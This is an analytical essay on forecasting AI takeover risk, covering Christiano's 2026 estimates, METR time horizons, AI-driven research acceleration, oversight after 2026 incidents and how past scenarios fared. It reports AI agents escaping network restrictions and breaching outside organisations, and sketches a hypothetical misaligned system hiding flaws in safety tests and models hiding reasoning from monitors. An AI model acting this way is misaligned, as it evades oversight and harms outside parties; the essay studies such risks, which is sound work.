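In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who wrote the 2019 story of gradual loss of control, gave much higher odds in an interview with Patel (2026), titled *Paul Christiano*. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he was speaking for himself. He put the chance of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that slowed them much. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

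If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, a takeover risk above 10% in a world with a one-third chance of superintelligence implies that he puts the chance of takeover, given superintelligence, above 30%.

Christiano's most widely repeated figure comes from a lecture series that month. He said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He also said that the risk of a takeover within three years was high, but he did not apply the coin-flip figure to that period. He hoped the real risk was much lower, because he did not expect developers to take the fastest route.

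Christiano stressed that he did not base any of these figures on a quantitative model or a set of similar past events, but his reasons can still be examined. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) describes two recent developments that changed Christiano's mind. AI systems had become very good at research in mathematics and computer science, and data from Anthropic and METR suggested that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled within a year. Both developments are evidence for a fast takeoff, but they have less bearing on whether people would lose control after one.

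For that step, Christiano argued that humanity might find it hard to recover if a much more capable model did what OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Mowshowitz accepts this but suspects that many people do not. He notes that such a system might stop once it had its reward, or people might notice in time.

The panel's 1% by 2030 and Christiano's 10% within a year refer to different events, since a takeover could happen without killing a tenth of humanity. But the gap is too wide for this difference to explain all of it.

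### Why P(B given A) does not show that A causes B

The two forecasts also have different kinds of condition. Christiano's coin flip depends on a choice that developers could make or avoid, while the panel's forecast depends on a state of the world that many things could bring about. The chance of B after learning that A has happened can differ from the chance of B if somebody deliberately causes A. McCaslin and colleagues allowed any link in their trees, causal or not, and did not ask the interviewees which kind they meant.

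The experts thought extinction about twice as likely if AI shut large numbers of people out of public life by 2030 as if it did not. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why, since such a shock might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that this kind of harm might not provoke a useful response. By contrast, the worried group in the adversarial collaboration said that escalating incidents that killed many people or did great damage would lower its estimate, mostly because society would react.

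Both effects can operate at once. In the invented example below, AI systems are dangerous in 200 of 1,000 futures, and a warning halves the risk in those futures because governments respond.

| | Dangerous systems | Safe systems |
|---|---|---|
| Futures with a warning | 100 | 40 |
| Catastrophes after a warning | 20 | 0 |
| Futures without a warning | 100 | 760 |
| Catastrophes without a warning | 40 | 0 |

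Catastrophe occurs in 20 of the 140 futures with a warning (14%), but in only 40 of the 860 without one (5%). Someone who learns of a warning should therefore become more worried. Yet the warnings in this example prevent some catastrophes. If a company hid them all, the number of catastrophes would rise from 60 to 80.

The same assumption can even make one group more worried and another less. When asked to assume that no capable and aligned AI exists by 2070, the experts became more worried because they pictured a world full of misaligned systems. The superforecasters became slightly less worried, perhaps because they pictured a world without AI that capable. Neither answer is evidence that preventing aligned AI would be safe.

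For the same reason, a government that slowed AI down could not count on cutting the risk of catastrophe from the panel's 10% estimate to its 2% estimate. Rapid progress might be more common in worlds where countries are racing and regulation is weak, and a slowdown could leave both problems in place. Speed itself probably explains some of the difference, because the forecasters' point about time to adapt is a causal argument, but the survey cannot show how much.

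Forecasters can better estimate a condition's causal effect by choosing conditions that leave everything else the same. A treaty that passes easily probably comes from a world in which governments were already cautious. If forecasters instead compare a treaty that passes by one vote with one that fails by one vote, the politics beforehand are nearly identical, and most of the remaining difference in outcomes comes from the treaty. The two endings of *AI 2027* have this structure, because they share a history up to a 6–4 vote.

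## The variables that decide the path, and how to forecast them

In *AI 2027*, the vote is hard because DeepCent is only two months behind, and it matters because a few months are enough to solve alignment. Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose both values when they wrote the story. Plan A instead varies the strength of oversight, scenarios of gradual loss of control vary the speed of adoption, and misuse scenarios vary who can use the strongest systems.

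Six variables account for most of the differences between these scenarios. The table lists a measurable proxy for each.

| Variable | Proxy | Latest reading | Who forecasts it | A high value favours | A low value favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | Growth of a capability index compared with its past rate | About twice the past rate at Anthropic (October 2026) | AI Futures Project; experts and superforecasters in a METR study | The Race ending of *AI 2027* | Slow, manageable adoption |
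| Lead over rivals | Months until the next developer catches up | None that covers unreleased models | AI Futures Project, as an assumption in its scenarios | Time for a pause, or a seizure of power by the leader | A race in which nobody dares to pause |
| Deployment speed | Share of firms that use AI | 22% of American firms (2026) | Executives, for their own firms | Gradual loss of control | Time to find faults before people depend on AI |
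| Oversight strength | Time from an incident to its discovery | About a week at OpenAI (July 2026) | Forecasting Research Institute, for government restrictions | Plan A, or a pause that works | A takeover or coup that people notice too late |
| Difficulty of alignment | No good one | None | Carlsmith; Forecasting Research Institute's experts | The Race ending, even after a pause | The Slowdown ending, or misuse of obedient AI |
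| Breadth of access | The open-weight lag | About three months (October 2025) | No regular forecast; Epoch AI tracks the lag | Attacks by small groups | Power for whoever controls the systems |

Several of these variables can help or harm depending on the others. For example, a long lead gives a company time that it could use to fix its systems if it is cautious, or to plan a coup if it is ambitious. A forecast of one variable is therefore of limited use without some idea of the rest.

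### How long a task AI can do

The best-known proxy for capability is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an AI agent attempts each one six times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

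chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The choice of a 50% success rate greatly affects the horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces figures from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes. These figures imply that k is about 0.6. On the same curve, the model would have a 56% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 40-hour one. It would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a human about 20 seconds or less. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on its methods.

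The human in the comparison is also new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the code well would often be much faster. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work. An AI system could therefore have a 12-hour horizon and still be unable to replace anyone for a day.

METR can measure a model's horizon well only if the model fails plenty of the tasks, and the best models now fail too few. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. In May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was already imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The ends of that interval are more than three doublings apart, or about a year of progress if horizons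 double every four months.

Extrapolation also assumes that every doubling is an equally large step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by re-analysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the equally tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models that passed through the easy range therefore probably seemed to improve faster than they did. This doesn't make the recent trend less impressive, because the best models are now beyond that range and each doubling since has been harder.

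METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. However, when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

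These two failures are some evidence for a slower takeoff than the coding results alone would suggest. In *AI 2027*, most of the speedup comes from research taste rather than coding, and designing a useful test takes research taste. But two kinds of task are a small sample, and agents were poor at coding too not long ago.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a post on the technology writer Ramez Naam's blog, goes further. It argues from OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI that horizons on real research are much shorter than the benchmarks imply. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This is a strong objection because it concerns the work that would drive a takeoff. But staff choose which tasks to give an AI and may try harder ones as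 the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

A time horizon measures what AI can do, but fast-takeoff scenarios depend more on how much AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic made the ratings with its own models, so the index needs an outside check.

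For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

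Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still used AI mostly as an assistant. That is hard to reconcile with an index in which Claude leads a quarter of the research, unless "leads" allows for much closer human involvement than the word suggests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that employees in informal polls thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered those answers very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into them, and a programmer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

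The factor of two is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR also acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster. But estimates rose as newer models entered the data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) lists at least 1.5 in one Anthropic report in September, then 1.7, then METR's 1.9 for the growth of Anthropic's capability index. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Plan A forecasters, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

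A rough calculation connects METR's figure with the multiplier in *AI 2027*, which applies only to algorithms. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, it lifts overall progress from 1 to 1.8. If algorithms normally contribute half of progress and computing power contributes the other half at its usual pace, then

0.5 × multiplier + 0.5 = 1.8

and the multiplier is 2.6. The story has 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. Mowshowitz thinks reality is several months ahead of the story, while this calculation puts it roughly on schedule. METR's range is wide enough for either to be right.

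An acceleration can still fade. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when it would sustain itself, which they define as progress continuing to speed up with no growth in human researchers or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

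The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that making algorithms about 2.7 times more efficient adds 6.5 points. Nobody has properly measured the middle quantity, which is how much each additional point on the index raises research productivity. For the product of the three quantities to exceed 1, each point would have to make research more than about 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

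They then made a rough estimate of the actual value. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was little evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers more recently reported working four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but appears to be strengthening.

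The 15% threshold is uncertain, so 9% may not fall below it. They also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7%. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation shows what to measure, but the available data are not enough to tell whether AI companies are above or below the threshold.

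*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Suppose a company finds a 10% improvement, and the improved AI helps it find a further 6%, then 3.6%, and so on. The reproduction number is 0.6, and the gains add up to 25% before they die out. If the number were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last. The two cases can look alike at first, because progress can be fast even when the number is below 1, if the company has bought more chips, and can still look ordinary shortly after the number passes 1. METR's factor of two is therefore compatible with both a temporary spurt and the start of something like the takeoff in *AI 2027*.

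The acceleration might also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the skills for improving algorithms from the broader skills that matter to the economy. AI could become superhuman at speeding up code, where a computer can check the result, while its judgement improves slowly. METR's November results fit this pattern so far. A narrow acceleration would produce many solved mathematics problems and better chips before it produced a system that could outmanoeuvre a government, though it might also lead researchers to a method that extends the gains to other skills.

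Whether the acceleration continues depends partly on shortages. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view changed several times during the assessment. Cunningham and colleagues also point to politics. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects.

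Forecasters did not anticipate much of this. In a METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%. If Anthropic's index tracks effective compute, that growth rate has nearly doubled with three years left, so both forecasts now look low. Modellers who follow AI full-time have also had trouble forecasting its progress. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported in January that the AI Futures Project had postponed its forecast date for superintelligence to 2034. By July, the project's main forecast for a world without Plan A had superintelligence arriving around 2031.

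Better data would be the easiest way to improve these forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A company could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would show whether a shortage of chips is likely to stop the feedback loop of AI improving AI, which is one of the main disputes about takeoff speed.

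### Two speeds of deployment

Outside AI companies, adoption is broad but shallow. The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months of Census Bureau surveys, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. At that rate, about six points a year, it would take almost ten years to reach 80%. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found faster growth among very large firms, 40% of which were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

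Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. If productivity means output per worker, these forecasts imply that firms will need about 0.6% fewer workers, or 0.2% fewer a year. That is very close to the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe and far from mass unemployment.

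Deployment is much faster inside AI companies. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A single national adoption rate is a poor guide to the scenarios because they depend on deployment in different places. *AI 2027* requires fast deployment in only a few research laboratories, and could reach the committee vote while nine in ten firms elsewhere still noticed no difference. Gradual loss of control requires it nearly everywhere, which the surveys suggest is still years away.

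But none of these surveys measures dependence on AI, which removes people's ability to change course. A firm that uses AI to draft emails counts the same as one that has dismissed the only staff who could do its accounts. A better proxy would be how long an organisation could keep working if its AI systems stopped. Researchers could ask organisations to estimate this, since regulators already make banks plan for failures of this kind.

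### What the summer of 2026 revealed about oversight

Strong oversight requires people to notice a problem, stop the system, and keep it stopped until they have fixed the problem. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about each step.

People were slow to notice when AI agents attacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own supposedly isolated agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that went back to April.

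Problems may also become harder to notice. Developers can often read a model's reasoning because the model writes it down, and the Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task, in human working time, OpenAI's flagship model can do without writing any reasoning. The estimate is rough because the test is nearly too easy for the model, but the 50% horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same team's earlier median forecast was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A model that can do half an hour of human work this way may still write down its reasoning honestly, but its supervisors have less reason to assume that the written reasoning contains everything important.

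OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses cost money during a close race, so they count against scenarios in which no company would slow down voluntarily.

They were not long enough to prevent a repeat. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The second pause was broader than the first, but OpenAI alone decided when to end it, saying it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

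Outsiders can now see more of what happens inside AI companies. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. METR's assessment at Anthropic was separate from these commitments, but it shows what such access can achieve. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two and an acknowledgement that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

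The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, a conclusion nobody outside could have reached from the public version.

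Outsiders can't fully check METR's work either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would be commercially harmful and would help other developers go faster. His argument is reasonable for a company in a race, and it is the reason Plan A requires every company to publish its methods.

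Current oversight is weakest at stopping a company that wants to continue. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. A company can also overrule its internal inspectors or reorganise them. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in August OpenAI dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. Bilge writes for a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and OpenAI may have given the work to other staff.

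Time to discovery is a useful proxy for the first part of oversight, but it covers only incidents that were eventually discovered, so a developer that never looked for incidents would have a perfect record. The proxy works only alongside a count of how often outsiders test whether the monitors catch a planted problem.

### Alignment and leads are the hardest to measure

The difficulty of alignment has no good proxy. If a model passes every test of honesty, it may be honest, or it may have learned what the testers look for. If it fails, the cause may be a deep problem or careless training. The incidents of 2026 show that current systems sometimes act against their developers' wishes, but not how much work it would take to prevent this in a much more capable system.

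This gap is especially unfortunate because the experts in the *Conditional Trees* study expected to learn most from this variable. Their best questions, however, concerned 2070, which is too late to inform decisions in 2027. A more useful experiment would resemble one in *AI 2027*, where researchers deliberately build misaligned models and test whether their methods can find and correct the fault. A success rate that fell with each more capable generation would suggest the problem was getting harder.

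A company's lead is easier to define but almost as hard to observe. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, all of which are missing from comparisons of public models. Acceleration also reduces the time that a given lead provides. Suppose two companies are five points apart on an index that normally rises by 15 points a year, so the follower is four months behind. If both companies double their speed, the same five points equal two months, and the leader has half as long for safety tests. Embedded evaluators at several companies could compare unreleased models privately and publish only the gap.

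Breadth of access is easier to forecast because anyone can test an open-weight model, although the average lag behind frontier models is a poor guide to the lag for any one dangerous skill.

### One warning under strong and weak oversight

A short scenario shows how oversight and alignment work together. All the probabilities below are invented.

A company uses a new AI system to design its successor. The system is misaligned and has begun to hide flaws in the successor's safety tests. The company's only warning will come one night when two copies of the system give incompatible explanations for the same test result.

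Under strong oversight, evaluators from outside the company read the system's logs every morning and have legal authority to halt its work. Under weak oversight, a small internal team reads a sample of the logs once a week, and the directors have signed a voluntary pledge.

| Step | Strong oversight | Weak oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody sees the warning | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The company pauses, if somebody saw it | 0.8 | 0.3 |
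| The pause lasts long enough to fix the system, if there is one | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three happen | 0.36 | 0.075 |

In 1,000 hypothetical futures that all contain this system, strong oversight lets an evaluator spot the contradiction in 900. She asks for a halt. The directors object that a rival is three months behind, but they agree to the halt in 720 of those futures. The researchers then search for the fault and retrain the system. In half of the 720, they succeed before political pressure or the rival's progress ends the pause, which leaves 360 good outcomes.

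With weak oversight, the weekly sample misses the contradictory explanations in 500 of the 1,000 futures, and work continues as normal. In the other 500, an engineer raises the alarm, but the evidence is ambiguous and her manager has a launch date to meet, so the company pauses in only 150. Its researchers are just as skilled and the problem is just as hard, so they fix the system in half of those 150 futures, or 75.

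Strong oversight makes a good outcome almost five times as likely, but most futures with strong oversight still end badly. Of the 640 failures, 360 happen at the last step. Even if evaluators saw every warning and stopped the company every time, the chance of success would rise only to 50%.

Now suppose that alignment is easier than people feared, and a pause is long enough 90% of the time. The chance of success becomes

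0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648

with strong oversight and

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.135

with weak oversight. The same change adds about 29 percentage points in the first case and 6 in the second. Easy alignment is of little use to a company that never stops to do it.

In this example, the most informative step to forecast is the last one, how often a pause would be long enough. Suppose a forecaster thinks this probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and has no idea which kind of oversight the company will have. Her overall estimate of success is about 22%. Learning the kind of oversight would move it by about 14 points, up to 36% or down to 7.5%. Learning how often a pause would be long enough would move it by about 17 points, up to 39% or down to 4%. This last step depends mainly on the difficulty of alignment, the variable without a good proxy. It also depends on the company's lead, because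 a rival two years behind allows a longer pause than one two months behind.

A government that already has weak oversight should probably start instead by raising its chance of a pause. An increase from 0.3 to 0.8 would raise the chance of success from 7.5% to 20%, while easier alignment would raise it only to 13.5%. Governments can also pass a law about inspectors, whereas they have no way to make alignment easy.

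Forecasters could start on the last step by asking a near-term question, such as whether any developer that pauses a misaligned system before 2029 will fix it within three months. Independent evaluators would have to decide whether the fix worked by testing the repaired system in situations its developers had not seen. If the developer's own claim were enough, the quick fixes in the Race ending of *AI 2027* would count as a success.

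## How well scenarios have predicted, and why they mislead

Nobody yet knows whether a company that paused a misaligned system would repair it in time, but older claims are easier to check. *What 2026 looks like* and the first chapters of *AI 2027* describe months that have passed, and several groups of forecasters made predictions about the same period.

### The 2021 scenario after five years

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader graded 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024 from Kokotajlo's essay.

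| Year | Fully correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post prints totals of 8 and 6 for the last two columns, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.)

The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Some decline is natural because each chapter builds on the one before, so early mistakes carry forward. Getting more than half fully right is still impressive for an essay that came out before ChatGPT. One success was Kokotajlo's prediction that by 2023 AI companies would earn back the cost of training a model within about a year. Collier (2026), who discussed the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, singled out another. Kokotajlo had predicted that companies would lose interest in simply making models bigger,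 and would instead let them run for longer, take notes and check one another's work. AI agents operate roughly this way today.

The grades are rough, though. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. The grader lists Kokotajlo's prediction that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among his most impressive, while Collier counts it as a miss. The essay's record also reflects a selection effect, since many people guessed about AI in 2021 and this essay is famous because it turned out well. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had been lucky with the exact years.

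He did better on technology than on society. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide Americans into separate online worlds by 2026, with conservatives and liberals using different AI systems, but he told Collier that he had basically gotten this wrong. The effect may be smaller than he feared, or harder to see, since people who run fake accounts do not publish their results. He also thought new factories would ease the chip shortage by 2024, but it got worse. His weaker record on society matters for takeover scenarios because they depend heavily on how governments and the public react.

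### AI 2027 against its first year

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. For each quantity, the team estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule. The overall pace was about 0.65.

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
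| Leading company's yearly revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over the next | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

At this pace, the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end around the middle of 2029. The year 2027 began 21 months after publication, and 21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32 months. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

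Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their own predictions, and their choices affected the result. AI systems' time horizons were advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the team's published graph, which contained an error. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have raised the overall pace from 0.65 to 0.75. To their credit, they chose the less flattering average. The grade for how much AI speeds up research is the least reliable. One of the team explained on the blog Second Thoughts that it was low mostly because they had changed their minds about how large the speedup was to begin with.

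By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the story's pace. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's findings at Anthropic to estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. That would put the acceleration five months ahead of the story. They all now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will have AI systems in 2027 that it would rather keep as researchers than the best human team in the world.

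This would vindicate the scenario's date, but it is also a large forecasting failure. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. The team's dates moved later during 2025 and then came back to 2027, so any single date from them needs wide error margins. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He suspects many people are now correcting for evidence they should have noticed months ago.

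Anthropic's redactions also make the evidence behind the new dates hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people raising the alarm as a small world. Because many of their new forecasts start from the same METR report, their agreement adds little independent support.

Other indicators can make *AI 2027* look too cautious or far too fast, depending on which one is cited. On revenue, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the leading company in the story earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. On time horizons, a model running at the story's speed would have AI completing tasks of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, at an 80% success rate. Todd thinks AI is on track for six hours,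 a twentieth of that. The gap supports the complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that *AI 2027* overestimates how long a task AI can do on its own.

None of these grades covers the theft of Agent-2, Agent-4's hidden goals, the committee's vote or the takeover. A commenter on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. The record so far is evidence about the pace of AI progress, but it provides very little evidence about whether that progress would end with people losing control.

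### Most forecasters were too slow

A natural comparison for these scenarios is conventional AI forecasting. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the probability each group had given to what AI actually achieved.

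| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
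| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The same improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent mistakes would be. The forecasters also expected green hydrogen to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so general caution about technology doesn't fully explain their AI forecasts.

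Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Trend lines do well when things change slowly or steadily, as most things in the tournament did, but every fast-takeoff scenario assumes that change will stop being slow or steady.

The most accurate forecasters disagreed about the danger, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about risks by 2100. An expert's better record of predicting results on mathematics tests therefore gives little reason to adopt his fears of extinction, or to dismiss the doubts of a superforecaster who predicted those results poorly.

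Todd found the same order in forecasts of the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that if these company heads say something will happen in six months, it will take six to 18. He also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters, including Todd, did correctly expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

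The largest error Todd reports comes from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet finished checking it.

A detailed model can go just as wrong because of one bad estimate, even if the others are good. The researcher Ajeya Cotra made an influential forecast of when AI would match the human brain. According to Scott Alexander's review of it, quoted in the forum discussion of the *AI 2027* grades, she predicted the growth in spending and the price of chips quite well, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, and the second 243 times.

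### Why extra detail convinces people

The chain rule implies that adding an event to a story can never make it more probable, but people often judge as if it could. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their most famous experiment, they described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. About 85% of the students they asked thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

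Another of their experiments is closer to scenario writing. In July 1982 they questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that America and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The typical answers were 0.14% and 0.47%, even though the second event is a special case of the first. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which apparently made the combined event seem more likely.

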